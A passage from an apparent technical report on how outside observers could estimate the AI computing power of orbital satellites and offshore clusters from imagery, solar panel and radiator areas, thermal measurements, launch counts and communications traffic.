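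Changes in brightness give more information. A tumbling satellite flickers as its flat sides reflect sunlight, while a working one brightens and fades smoothly in a pattern that depends on its shape. Analysts can compare this pattern with those of known satellites. A computing satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would keep its panels facing the Sun and hardly need to turn, so its pattern would be steady, but a radar satellite's pattern would be steady too.

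A satellite's spectrum gives some idea of its materials, because solar cells, white paint and metal foil reflect light differently. But when the satellite appears only as a dot, its spectrum mixes light from all its parts, and solar panels and white radiators are standard equipment. The spectrum might help show that two satellites were built differently, but not what either was for.

LeoLabs' *Detect, monitor, and assess orbital threats* says the company classifies more than 26,000 objects using properties that include the strength of the radar echo and the ratio of area to mass. Trackers can infer that ratio without seeing a satellite's shape, because air drag and the pressure of sunlight push a large, light object off course faster than a compact, heavy one. Starcloud-3 would have about 600 square metres of panels and a mass of three tonnes, or 0.2 square metres per kilogram. The ratio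 for the first V2 Minis, which had a mass of around 800 kg, was 0.13. The difference is probably too small to identify a computing satellite, especially as the effect of drag depends on which way the panels face. LeoLabs also offers software that groups satellites by physical similarity, but its description includes no error rates.

### Pictures of satellites

Pictures of the satellite itself are much more useful. Most of the planned satellites would be close enough for good ones, at least at first, because SpaceX needs a further approval before it can go above 600 km, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). At that distance, the basic physics gives these limits:

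| Method | What limits the detail | Smallest detail at 600 km |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ground telescope | Turbulent air, which blurs images by about 1 arcsecond | about 3 m |
| 3.6 m telescope that corrects for turbulence | Size of the mirror | about 16 cm |
| Imaging radar with 2 GHz of bandwidth | Range of frequencies in the pulse | about 7.5 cm |
| Commercial imaging satellite | Size of the telescope and pixels | about 30 cm |

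An imaging radar separates the near parts of a satellite from the far parts by the timing of their echoes. The finest difference it can distinguish is

speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth) = 300,000,000 ÷ (2 × 2,000,000,000) = 0.075 m.

An imaging radar can tell a satellite's left side from its right because the satellite appears to rotate as it passes overhead, which shifts the frequency of each side's echo by a slightly different amount. The resolution doesn't depend on distance, so the image stays sharp as long as the echo is strong enough. Germany and the United States both have radars that do this.

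Imaging satellites capture finer detail at closer range, so a camera that resolves 30 cm from 600 km resolves 5 cm from 100 km. In December 2025 Vantor, which supplies some of Epoch AI's images of data centres, photographed a malfunctioning Starlink satellite from 241 km away at a resolution of about 12 cm. Opportunities come up often because many imaging satellites and most of the planned computing satellites use sun-synchronous orbits, whose planes cross near the poles. But the two satellites have to reach the crossing at about the same moment, and they pass each other at several kilometres a second.

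At 10 cm per pixel, Starcloud-3's panels could fill an area of about 200 by 300 pixels. A dish antenna one metre across would be ten pixels wide and easy to recognise, and a laser terminal would be a few pixels. The chips would be hidden inside the body, so an analyst would have to infer that the satellite was for computing because it had a great deal of power, large radiators and no antenna or camera big enough to need them.

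A computing satellite's radiators could be mistaken for a radar satellite's antenna. Radiators work best edge-on to the Sun, so designers would normally set them at right angles to the solar panels. Sentinel-1's radar antenna is flat and 12 metres long, and in a dawn-dusk orbit an antenna that points at the ground is also edge-on to the Sun. A thermal image would help tell them apart, despite its coarser pixels, because a working radiator is warm all over.

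### Computing as a second job

A computing satellite may also have another function. TakeMe2Space plans to launch two satellites in late 2028, each carrying ten Nvidia chips and a camera that can photograph the ground at about one-metre resolution. The company describes them as the smallest unit of an orbital data centre. An analyst with a good picture would notice the camera and label them Earth-observation satellites, which would be correct but would leave out the computing.

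Google's test satellite is a similar case. Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit* (2026) describes it as one of a group of satellites from Planet Labs, a company best known for photographing the Earth. Someone who knew only the manufacturer would probably misjudge its purpose.

The amount of computing that could go unnoticed like this is limited by power. The TakeMe2Space satellites generate about 1.5 kW each. If every working satellite in orbit devoted that much to chips, the total would be

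15,800 × 1.5 kW ≈ 24 MW,

less than half of the 50 MW cluster used as an example in earlier sections. Small secondary payloads could therefore evade identification without adding up to much.

Large communications satellites have more spare capacity. Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy weighs about as much as a typical commercial satellite payload, so its weight would not make the satellite carrying it unusual, but its power use might. A GB300 rack on the ground draws 140 kW, while large communications satellites generate roughly 15 to 30 kW. A satellite able to run the whole system would need several times the usual solar panel area, which would be visible in images. A few chips from such a rack could run on the normal power supply, and an observer could miss them.

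### One computing satellite among 10,000

Suppose a company operates 10,000 communications satellites, about as many as SpaceX's Starlink network, and one of them, of similar build, is full of computing chips. Software that classified satellites correctly 99 per cent of the time would wrongly flag about 100 ordinary ones and might also flag the computing one. Analysts could then photograph the suspects, but this would help only if the computing satellite looked different at close range. If its radiators were no larger than a communications satellite's, they would need other evidence, such as its radio traffic. SpaceX told the FCC that its computing satellites would normally communicate by laser rather than radio.

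A single satellite hardly matters for an agreement on AI computing, though. At 120 kW and 2 kW a chip, it would hold 60 chips. A 50 MW cluster spread through the same fleet would need about 400 satellites, or 4 per cent of the total, and then the observer would not have to check them all. If analysts photographed 100 of the 10,000 at random, the chance that at least one was a computing satellite would be

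1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent.

Even if observers recognised a computing satellite in only half the pictures that showed one, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the fleet had only one computing satellite, the same 100 pictures would have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

The sampling argument assumes that analysts can recognise a computing satellite in a picture, but nobody seems to have tested how reliably they can. There have been few to practise on, and the ones in orbit are far smaller than those the companies plan. The argument also assumes that the sample is random. If the operator kept its computing satellites in one orbital shell or launched them in one batch, an observer who sampled by launch would do better or worse depending on which launches they happened to pick.

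SpaceX has announced that its Starmind satellites are for computing, so an observer could take that as given and count them. SpaceX also has to report to the FCC every six months how many have stopped working and how many have re-entered the atmosphere. The difficulty would be identifying a military or communications satellite that looked like the rest, which is a different concern from finding AI chips.

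### Why heat makes a large satellite harder to hide

A small satellite that uses a few hundred watts can be compact and dark, and trackers may have to search for it again if it changes orbit. Such a satellite is a minor worry for a state monitoring an agreement on computing, because a few hundred watts would not run even one GB300 chip with its supporting equipment.

A satellite with 120 kW of chips can't be small, because it needs hundreds of square metres of panels in full sunlight. It also has to give off the 120 kW as infrared radiation. Spread evenly in all directions, that would deliver

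120,000 W ÷ (4π × 600,000² m²) ≈ 0.00000003 W per square metre

to an observer 600 km away. This sounds tiny, but it is roughly a thousand times what the bright star Vega delivers at the wavelengths infrared telescopes use from the ground. Blacker paint would reduce the reflected sunlight without reducing the heat. The satellite could give off more of its heat in one direction than another, and it would then look fainter to some observers and brighter to others. Astronomers see the same property as a nuisance, and the American Astronomical Society warned the FCC that heat from the Starmind satellites could interfere with infrared observations, as Qazinform reported.

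But infrared brightness is no better than visible brightness for telling computing satellites from others. A Starlink V2 Mini's panels receive about 143 kW of sunlight, and such panels reflect 5 to 20 per cent of it, according to Marcy. Nearly all of the remaining 115 to 135 kW ends up as heat, whether the satellite uses its electricity for radio or for chips. However, a communications satellite gives off most of its heat from the panels themselves, while a computing satellite needs separate radiators for the heat from its chips.

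## Could solar panels and radiators reveal how much computing is in orbit?

A satellite has no grid connection, fuel deliveries or cooling water. It usually gets its electricity from solar panels, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the satellite can shed only by radiating it. An observer with a good picture can therefore measure both the surfaces that collect power and the surfaces that radiate heat, which is rarely possible for a facility on land or at sea. Converting those areas into kilowatts requires assumptions about things the picture doesn't show.

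### From panel area to power

At the Earth's distance, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. A solar panel turns part of this into electricity:

electrical power = panel area × 1,361 W × efficiency.

The design with the most published figures is SpaceX's AI1. When the company presented it in June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that its panels would supply 150 kW in total, at 250 watts per square metre. That implies an area of

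150,000 ÷ 250 = 600 square metres

and an efficiency of 250 ÷ 1,361, or about 18 per cent.

An analyst who had measured the 600 square metres of panels would still have to guess the cells' efficiency. Marcy assumes 25 per cent, which would give 204 kW. The best solar cells made for spacecraft convert about 30 per cent of sunlight to electricity, which would give 245 kW. The spectrum of the reflected sunlight might help identify the type of cell, because silicon cells and the more efficient gallium-based ones reflect light differently.

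Measuring the area is easier. AI1 is 70 metres from tip to tip, so 600 square metres of panels would be about 8.6 metres wide on average. In a picture with 10 cm pixels, misjudging the width by one pixel would change the estimated area by about 1 per cent. The panels would usually appear at an angle, but analysts can correct for that because they know where the camera, the satellite and the Sun were.

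According to *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), by Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, converting and distributing a satellite's power wastes 5 to 12 per cent of it before it reaches the chips. Radiation and wear also reduce the panels' output to between 75 and 95 per cent of its original level by the end of the satellite's life, so designers fit larger panels than the satellite needs at first. Depending on these losses and on a panel efficiency between 18 and 30 per cent, 600 square metres of panels could support about 97 to 221 kW of computing. The geometric mean of that range is about 146 kW, and the true figure should lie within a factor of 1.5 of it. That is close to the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI claims for data centres on land, although Epoch AI could check some of its estimates against permits.

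Turyshev's design for 1 MW of computing needs 5,640 square metres of panels. At the same ratio, AI1's panels would support 106 kW, compared with the average of 120 kW that SpaceX promises. The close match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 106 kW comes from a model and the 120 kW from a company that has not yet launched the satellite.

The orbit matters too. In a dawn-dusk orbit the panels work almost all the time, but Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reported that some of the authorised satellites would fly at an inclination of 30° to the equator. They would spend about a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow. To keep the chips running there, the panels have to charge batteries while they are in sunlight. Turyshev gives the extra capacity this takes as

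panel power ÷ load = 1 + (1 − f) ÷ (f × b),

where f is the fraction of time in sunlight and b is the battery's efficiency. If f is 0.65 and b is 0.9, the panels must produce 1.6 times the load, so a 150 kW array could run only about 94 kW continuously. An observer would know the orbit and could make this correction. The operator might instead leave out the batteries and stop the chips in the dark, in which case the full 150 kW would be available for two-thirds of the time.

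### When the design changes

The published figures for AI1 rose considerably within six months:

| | June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing power | 120 kW | 175 kW |
| Peak computing power | 150 kW | 250 kW |
| Solar panels | 150 kW | 210 to 250 kW |
| Radiators | 110 m² | 160 m² |
| Wingspan | 70 m | 70 to 75 m |

Most of the later figures come from The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?*, which gives 210 kW for the panels. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, reported Elon Musk's figure of more than 250 kW. SpaceX's own page, *Starmind*, kept the June payload figures through the summer. A 210 kW array would need batteries to reach a 250 kW peak, so the two figures may describe different versions of the design.

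At 250 watts per square metre, the larger array would cover 840 to 1,000 square metres. Its wingspan would grow by 7 per cent at most, while its power would grow by 40 to 67 per cent. Measuring the whole area would reveal the change, unless SpaceX had kept the 600 square metres and switched to better cells. Cells with an efficiency of 26 to 31 per cent would be enough to produce the new power figures, and the array might look much the same as before in a visible-light image.

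### From radiator area to power

A warm surface gives off heat according to the Stefan-Boltzmann law. For a radiator,

heat shed = area × (emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴ − heat absorbed per square metre).

Emissivity describes how well a surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Turyshev gives 0.8 to 0.95 for radiators. The temperature is in kelvin, which count from absolute zero, and 300 K is about 27°C. The area includes every face that can radiate to space.

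Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* gave AI1 up to 110 square metres of radiators. At peak load, each square metre would have to shed

150,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 1,360 watts.

With an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat, the radiator would have to be about 340 K (67°C) if both faces emitted and about 404 K (131°C) if only one did. The chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, and Turyshev considers even 350 K demanding for high-performance processors. So both faces almost certainly radiate, and Szondy describes the radiators as double-sided.

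The same reasoning gives an upper limit. At 350 K, two radiator faces of 110 square metres each shed about 168 kW, and the satellite could exceed that only with hotter chips or a heat pump, which would itself use power. But according to Turyshev, radiators can run at 300 to 400 K, and over that range these would shed between 91 and 287 kW. Radiator area alone is therefore a weaker guide than solar panel area.

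An estimate of a satellite's power based on existing hardware could be far too low. The International Space Station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kW over 422 square metres, according to figures cited by Tom's Hardware, or 166 watts per square metre. An analyst who applied that ratio to AI1 would estimate its power at 18 kW, about an eighth of the claimed peak.

The later figures are consistent with the earlier ones because average power and radiator area both rose by about 46 per cent, so each square metre would still shed roughly 1,090 watts on average. Szondy gives a radiator area of 110 square metres even for the more powerful satellite, but that figure was probably carried over from June. If it is right, the radiators would need to run at about 353 K in normal use.

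Radiators also absorb heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft. Turyshev calculates that a radiator needs 25 per cent more area if it absorbs a fifth as much heat as it emits. An observer who measured the emitted heat but ignored the absorbed heat would overestimate the computing by 25 per cent. Turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun removes the largest source of absorbed heat. At an altitude of 600 km, infrared from the Earth would still add about 180 watts per square metre to a face pointing straight down.

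Estimating computing from radiators works whatever the satellite's power source. The Soviet Union powered some radar satellites with small nuclear reactors, and a computing satellite with a reactor could have no solar panels. The reactor would need its own radiators, probably much hotter than the chips could tolerate, to shed its waste heat, so a thermal image might distinguish them from the chips' radiators. A reactor also emits gamma rays, which the atmosphere absorbs but an instrument in orbit could detect.

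### Measuring the heat

Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, small errors become large ones. For a radiator at 340 K, an error of 5 per cent is 17 degrees, and

1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22 and 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

so the power estimate would be off by about 20 per cent in either direction.

Measuring the radiator's brightness at infrared wavelengths of about 8 to 13 micrometres would avoid most of this error. The atmosphere lets this band through, and a surface anywhere between 300 and 400 K emits close to a third of its heat in it. An analyst could therefore multiply the measurement by three to get the total heat emitted, without knowing the temperature precisely. The analyst wouldn't need to know the emissivity either, provided it was similar at all wavelengths. The remaining errors would come from the instrument's calibration, the atmosphere and the angle of the radiator.

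There would be plenty of heat to measure. If AI1 shed 150 kW from both faces of its radiators, each face would emit 75 kW. An observer 600 km away who saw one face straight on would receive

75,000 W ÷ (π × 600,000² m²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre

across all wavelengths, before the atmosphere absorbed any. About 2 × 10⁻⁸ W of this would fall in the 8 to 13 micrometre band, which is again far more than a bright star delivers there, although following a satellite across the sky is harder than following a star.

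Heat from the solar panels is a bigger problem than the faintness of the signal. AI1's panels would intercept about 817 kW of sunlight and absorb 650 to 780 kW of it, if they reflect 5 to 20 per cent as Starlink panels do. They would convert 150 kW of what they absorb to electricity and radiate the rest as heat, so the radiators would emit only about a fifth of the satellite's heat.

If the chips stopped, the 150 kW that the panels had been supplying as electricity would stay in them as heat, so the satellite's total heat output would hardly change. A telescope that showed the satellite as a single dot might therefore record a similar amount of infrared whether the chips were busy or idle, although the satellite would emit it in different directions.

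To separate the radiators from the panels, an observer needs a sharper thermal image. A 3.6 metre telescope on the ground could resolve details of about 2 metres at this wavelength and distance, if the air did not blur them further. The image of a radiator 20 metres long and 5.5 metres wide would then be about ten resolvable points long and almost three wide. A thermal camera in orbit could do better. SatVu's first satellite could resolve roughly 3.5 metres on the ground from 500 km. A similar camera 100 km from the radiator would resolve 0.7 metres, and the radiator would fill more than 200 pixels.

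The viewing angle can also help an observer pick out the radiators. An observer directly beneath a dawn-dusk orbit would see the solar panels edge-on for the whole pass, because they face the Sun, which is off to one side. Radiators that faced the ground would be most visible when the satellite was overhead. To keep out the Earth's heat, a designer might instead turn the radiators' edges towards the ground and their faces forwards and backwards along the orbit. The observer would then have to measure them while the satellite was approaching or receding.

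Radiators could also be easier to distinguish from solar panels when a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. Thin panels cool within minutes in the dark, while radiators stay warm if batteries keep the chips running. This would work best for satellites in the 30° orbits, since those in dawn-dusk orbits seldom enter the shadow.

### One giant station or thousands of small satellites

Observers need less equipment to study larger structures. Marcy calculates that a station generating 5 GW at 25 per cent efficiency would need about 15 square kilometres of panels, equivalent to a square 3.9 km on each side. From 550 km below, that square would span 0.42° of the sky, compared with 0.53° for the full Moon. Anyone with binoculars could see its shape, and an amateur with a small telescope could measure the panels well enough to estimate the station's power.

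The estimate of its brightness is less certain. Marcy scales up from Starlink satellites, as in the estimate for Starcloud-3. The station would have about 140,000 times a Starlink's panel area, and

2.5 × log₁₀(140,000) ≈ 13,

so it would be 13 magnitudes brighter, at −5.5 to −7. This calculation uses no new observations, and the station would be brighter still if its operator did not darken it as SpaceX has darkened its Starlinks. The range of 1.5 magnitudes corresponds to a factor of four in light, so an observer who relied on brightness alone could misjudge the area by that much.

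Marcy's 5 GW is also the electricity the panels would generate, not the power the chips would receive. At the 5,640 square metres per megawatt in Turyshev's design, 5 GW of computing would take about 28 square kilometres, and the 15 square kilometre station would support only about 2.7 GW.

Splitting the 5 GW among AI1 satellites at 120 kW each would take about 41,700 of them. Their panels would cover 25 square kilometres in total, but each satellite would reach only magnitude 4.1 at its brightest, since its panel area would be about the same as Starcloud-3's. If they all flew in one dawn-dusk ring at 600 km, about 13 per cent of them, or some 5,500, would be above the horizon for an observer directly beneath the ring. Each would look like a faint dot to the naked eye, so estimating the total would require counting the satellites and measuring a sample of them with better instruments.

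### Counting satellites and launches

The total power capacity of a large constellation of identical satellites is the number of satellites multiplied by the power of each. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 AI1s at 120 kW, or 5,700 at 175 kW. Radars and telescopes should count objects of that size almost perfectly, so most of the uncertainty would come from the estimate of each satellite's power.

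Measuring more satellites would remove only some of that uncertainty. If each measurement had a random error of 25 per cent, the average of 100 would have an error of about 2.5 per cent. But if analysts assumed the wrong efficiency for the solar cells, their estimates for every satellite of that design would be off by the same proportion, and so would the total.

Some of the satellites might not compute. Turyshev describes a cluster in which 20 computing satellites share four gateway satellites, which handle traffic to and from the ground. An observer who assumed all 24 were computing satellites would overestimate the capacity by 20 per cent. Spares and failed satellites would also inflate the count.

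Counting launches is a second way to estimate how much computing is in orbit. Jin reports estimates of up to 30 to 50 satellites on each flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. At 175 kW per satellite, a gigawatt would take between 115 and 190 launches. An estimate based on weight is similar. SpaceX claims 70 kW per tonne, so a gigawatt of satellites would weigh about 14,300 tonnes and take 143 flights if each carries 100 tonnes. Even the 50 MW example cluster from earlier sections would take six to ten launches.

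The weight estimate depends on SpaceX's claim of about 14 kg per kilowatt of computing, which may be too optimistic. Turyshev puts the weight of an orbital data centre at 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, so a gigawatt would need 340 to 590 launches of 100 tonnes. An observer who wants an upper limit on the computing in orbit should still use SpaceX's figure, because it assigns the most computing to each tonne launched. The true total would probably be well below that limit, since Starships will also carry communications satellites and other cargo.

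The number of launches needed would stand out by present standards. SpaceX's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, set in 2025 (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Musk wants 30 Starship launches a day by 2030. At that rate, if every flight carried computing satellites, SpaceX could add a gigawatt every four to six days. An observer's estimate of the total would then be out of date within weeks, and an error in the number of satellites per launch would soon amount to gigawatts.

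Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* multiplies the one million authorised satellites by 175 kW each to get 175 GW. It compares this with an average of 55 GW for all the world's data centres in 2025, converted from an International Energy Agency figure. SpaceX's licence requires 100,000 satellites by 2035, or 17.5 GW at the same power per satellite. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, quoted by The Free Press Journal, calls the million-satellite goal "a fantasy", partly because the heat would be hard to shed. If Becker is right, observers should see the shortfall in the launch record long before they need to measure radiators.

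### From power to computing

An accurate figure for a satellite's power does not show that it runs AI chips. Jin notes that AI1's 250 kW array would be 20 per cent more powerful than the International Space Station's, which implies roughly 210 kW for the station. The station uses its electricity for life support and laboratories. An uncrewed satellite with panels that large could be running a powerful radar, electric thrusters or a communications payload, and the heat from its electronics would not show what they were for.

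At first, satellites that do computing will probably often do other work too. Turyshev thinks that orbital computing is most credible in the near term when it processes data collected in space or shares a satellite with a communications service. Competing with data centres on the ground would require much lower costs. The panels on a shared satellite would power both the radio equipment and the chips, so an observer could set only an upper limit on the computing.

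Even in a satellite built solely for computing, pumps, lasers and pointing systems use some of the power. SpaceX claims that doing without chillers and fans cuts cooling power to about a tenth of what is needed on the ground. If so, the correction factor for overheads would be smaller than the 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI uses on land. Turyshev is less confident, because keeping chips cooler requires faster pumping, which can sharply increase power use.

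When chips sit idle, the radiators cool but the solar panels stay the same size. At half load, AI1's radiators would cool from about 340 K to 286 K, which should be easy to detect in a sharp thermal image. The published averages for AI1 are 70 to 80 per cent of its peak, similar to facilities on land, so an observer would want several images over a few weeks to see both the usual and the highest load.

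An observer could estimate the number of chips from the same ratio of chips to power as on land. Live Trading News uses Nvidia's reference design of about 40,000 Rubin chips for 100 MW to estimate that an AI1 drawing 175 kW would hold about 70. Nvidia's space computer, Kyber Galaxy, has 72. The match is suggestive, but Nvidia has not said how many of these computers each satellite will carry, and Live Trading News presents its number as an indication of scale.

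SpaceX could change the type of chip without changing the satellite's exterior. TechSpot reported that the computing section is interchangeable, and that SpaceX plans to begin with Nvidia chips and later use radiation-hardened ones from its own factory project. Two satellites with identical panels and radiators could therefore differ in computing per megawatt as much as Colossus 2 and Horinger do.

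A satellite's chips cannot be newer than its launch, and nobody is likely to visit it to replace them, whereas an operator on land can replace old chips without changing the building. Knowing the launch date and which chips the owner could buy at the time would therefore considerably narrow the range of chips the satellite might carry.

Suppose thermal images showed that a satellite of unknown ownership used 120 kW for computing, give or take 25 per cent. If its chips could be either Huawei's or Nvidia's, and provided as much computing capacity per kilowatt as they do on land, the satellite's capacity would be between about 43 and 180 H100-equivalents. If the observer knew that the chips were Nvidia's, the range would be about 110 to 180.

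## What could communications traffic reveal?

The data going in and out of a facility might reveal whether its cluster is training a model, answering users' questions or doing something other than AI, which measurements of heat and power cannot show. An observer could try to learn where the facility's transmitter is, how much data it handles and what the data are.

Encryption hides the content of communications, but anyone who receives a transmitter's radio waves can still try to locate it. Encryption also adds few bytes, so the volume of encrypted traffic is close to the volume of the original data. However, many links transmit at a constant rate and fill the gaps with meaningless data, so an outsider may learn a link's capacity rather than how much it is used. Missile treaties restricted the encryption of test-flight data, but no comparable rule covers computing facilities.

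### Locating a transmitter at sea

A barge or ship without a cable has to communicate by radio or laser, most likely through a satellite terminal. As with a ship's radar, the signal's arrival times at two satellites place the transmitter on a curve across the sea. The signal's frequency gives a second curve, because it appears higher to an approaching satellite and lower to a receding one. Many ship terminals transmit at about 14 GHz, and for a satellite moving at 7.5 km a second the shift can reach

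14 GHz × 7.5 ÷ 300,000 = 350 kHz.

Two satellites in different places measure different shifts, so they can locate a transmitter without the third satellite that time differences alone would require.

According to ESA, each satellite operated by the French company Unseenlabs can locate a transmitter on its own, to within 1 km at best, and covers up to 300,000 square kilometres in a single pass. In August 2024 the company had 15 satellites, enough to revisit an area about every three hours. A ship at 10 knots travels about 55 km in that time, compared with 2,700 km in the six days between Sentinel-1 radar images, so a ship would be much easier to track if it were transmitting.

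A radar is easier to locate than a satellite terminal because it sweeps a powerful beam around the horizon, whereas the terminal's dish concentrates its signal on one satellite. A 60 cm dish transmitting at 14 GHz has a beam about 2.5° wide, which spreads to only 26 km at an altitude of 600 km. A satellite trying to locate the terminal would usually be outside this beam and receive only the weak signal that leaks out at the sides. HawkEye 360 (2019), an American company that sells radio-location data, lists satellite terminals and satellite phones among its targets, but cautions that accuracy varies with the type and strength of the signal.

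A single satellite can locate a transmitter accurately only if it can track the signal's underlying frequency and that frequency stays nearly constant (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025, *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit*). Otherwise it can only make a rough estimate from signal strength. With several receivers, analysts have to decide which measurements belong to which transmitter. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) describes this as difficult when the number of transmitters is unknown and changing, as it would be near a busy port.

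An observer can infer little about what a vessel does even from an accurate position, since most merchant ships carry a satellite terminal. The position would mainly help the observer decide where to point a camera.

### Lasers and cables

An outsider can receive much less from a laser beam. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google's Project Suncatcher, calculates that a beam from a 10 cm telescope spreads by about 19 millionths of a radian. After 5,000 km it would cover a spot with a radius of at least 95 metres. To intercept the lasers that SpaceX's computing satellites would normally use, an observer's satellite would have to fly within such a beam, close enough to the receiving satellite for trackers to notice.

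An optical fibre is harder still to monitor from a distance, because its light stays in the glass. But a seabed cable comes ashore at a landing station, which an observer may be able to find and photograph. The government that controls the landing point can ask the network operator how much data passes through, though for a cluster off another country's coast, that government would usually be the one under suspicion.

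Satellites that send data to the ground by laser need telescopes there to receive it, and an operator would want them at several sites because cloud blocks the beam. Counting the telescopes would give a rough upper limit on the traffic. The fastest demonstration that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, a NASA mission in 2023, reached 200 gigabits a second. But a computing constellation might not need its own ground stations. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that computing satellites send their answers by laser to a separate communications constellation, which delivers them to users by radio. An observer on the ground would receive only the communications satellites' signals, in which the computing satellites' answers would be mixed with other internet traffic.

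### How much traffic does a cluster produce?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured 12,534 tokens a second for each GB300 chip running the DeepSeek R1 model, with each user receiving 93 tokens a second. A rack of 72 chips would produce about 900,000 tokens a second on 140 kW, or 6.4 million per megawatt. An English token averages about four characters, or four bytes, so a 50 MW cluster would produce

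6.4 million × 50 × 4 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 10 Gbit/s.

Ten homes with one-gigabit fibre connections could carry that much.

Other estimates lead to similar traffic. In *GTC 2025 recap*, Lockwood (2025) takes figures from a speech by Nvidia's chief executive, who gave 2 million and 9.2 million tokens a second per megawatt for two generations of the company's chips. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) uses 0.374 joules per token it writes, or about 2.7 million tokens a second per megawatt. At these rates, the 50 MW cluster would send between 3 and 15 Gbit/s.

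The text that AI models process takes little bandwidth to transmit. According to *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026), Google reported processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026. At four bytes per token, that averages about 38 Gbit/s, less than half the roughly 100 Gbit/s that a single laser link between Starlink satellites carries.

The way an operator packages the text can matter more than the text itself. If the cluster sent each token in a separate packet with 100 bytes of addressing and formatting, the traffic would rise from 10 to about 270 Gbit/s with no additional computing. Other uses of the same cluster would produce very different amounts of traffic. The table rests on assumptions about file sizes, and for one-off transfers it gives the time they would take at 10 Gbit/s:

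| Use of the 50 MW cluster | Assumption | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Serving text | 4 bytes per token | About 10 Gbit/s, continuous |
| Generating video | One chip per live stream of 5 megabits a second | About 125 Gbit/s, continuous |
| Loading a model | 2.8 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 2.8 terabytes, 37 minutes |
| Loading text to train on | 50 trillion tokens | 200 terabytes, 44 hours |
| Loading video to train on | 10 million hours at 5 megabits a second | 22,500 terabytes, 7 months |

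The video figure is the least certain. If each stream needed ten chips instead of one, the traffic would fall to about 12 Gbit/s, nearly the same as for text. The model in the third row is the size of Kimi K3, one of the models NVIDIA uses to compare its chips. An operator could load a model or its training data before launch or in port, leaving no upload to observe. A cluster that spent months training a model might need to send out only the finished file, so it could have even less outside traffic than a cluster serving text.

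### From traffic back to computing

Even an observer who could measure 10 Gbit/s of text would have trouble estimating the size of the cluster. Operators can get more output from each chip by processing more requests together, but each user then waits longer. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The same traffic could therefore come from clusters that differ in size by a factor of about 30.

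The energy needed for each token also varies with the request. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* divides this energy between work shared by all the requests a system handles together and work that grows with the length of each conversation. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) similarly concludes that the same number of tokens can take different amounts of energy. An observer who could not read the traffic would not know how long the conversations were or how many the chips were handling at once.

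Traffic is an even weaker guide to computing when models are used for programming. In SemiAnalysis's recordings of real coding sessions, the median request contained 140,000 tokens, and in theory the cluster could reuse earlier work for about 99 per cent of them. If the user's software sent the whole conversation again at each step, most of the incoming traffic would require almost no new computing. Conversely, many models write long passages of hidden reasoning, which take a lot of computing but may never leave the cluster.

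Newer chips also produce more tokens from the same power. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) put the performance per megawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks at 5.4 times that of GB200 racks when running DeepSeek R1. Nvidia claims a gain of up to 30 times over GB300 racks on a programming benchmark, though SemiAnalysis, which runs the benchmark, had not yet reviewed that result. By comparison, an observer who measured a satellite's solar panels could estimate its power to within a factor of about 1.5.

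Changes in traffic over time might be more informative than the total volume. Traffic that rose and fell with the working day in one part of the world would suggest that the cluster was serving people there. Steady traffic would be ambiguous, because a link that fills its gaps with meaningless data also looks steady.

### Why joint training needs fast links

Training one model on many chips produces a great deal of traffic, but nearly all of it stays inside the cluster. Each chip typically uses its own share of the examples to calculate how the model should change, and the chips must combine their results before each new step. On a barge, short cables inside the hull carry this traffic, so an outside observer would detect none of it. A fleet of drifting wave-powered nodes would have to send it by radio or laser, which makes the fleet much better suited to separate tasks that each fit on one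 node.

In orbit, the same requirement could determine how close together the satellites fly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aim for about 10,000 Gbit/s on each link between satellites, a thousand times the traffic of the 50 MW text service. Existing commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 Gbit/s. The researchers propose using the kind of transceivers (devices that send and receive light) found in data centres, which need about 0.24 milliwatts of incoming light to reach 10,000 Gbit/s. At 5,000 km, a 5 watt laser would deliver at most 0.0016 milliwatts. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, so the satellites have to be much closer together.

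The researchers' example is a cluster of 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 km, all within 1 km of the central one and about 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours. The group would stay together mostly without thrust, because every satellite would follow a slightly different orbit that takes the same time to complete. The cluster would change shape twice per orbit, and small corrections would counter the effect of the Earth's bulge. At short range, each satellite could also run several laser beams side by side, which would increase capacity further. The researchers have tested the link only on a laboratory bench, where it carried 800 Gbit/s in each direction. The single test satellite that Google launched in October 2026 can't show whether 81 would hold formation.

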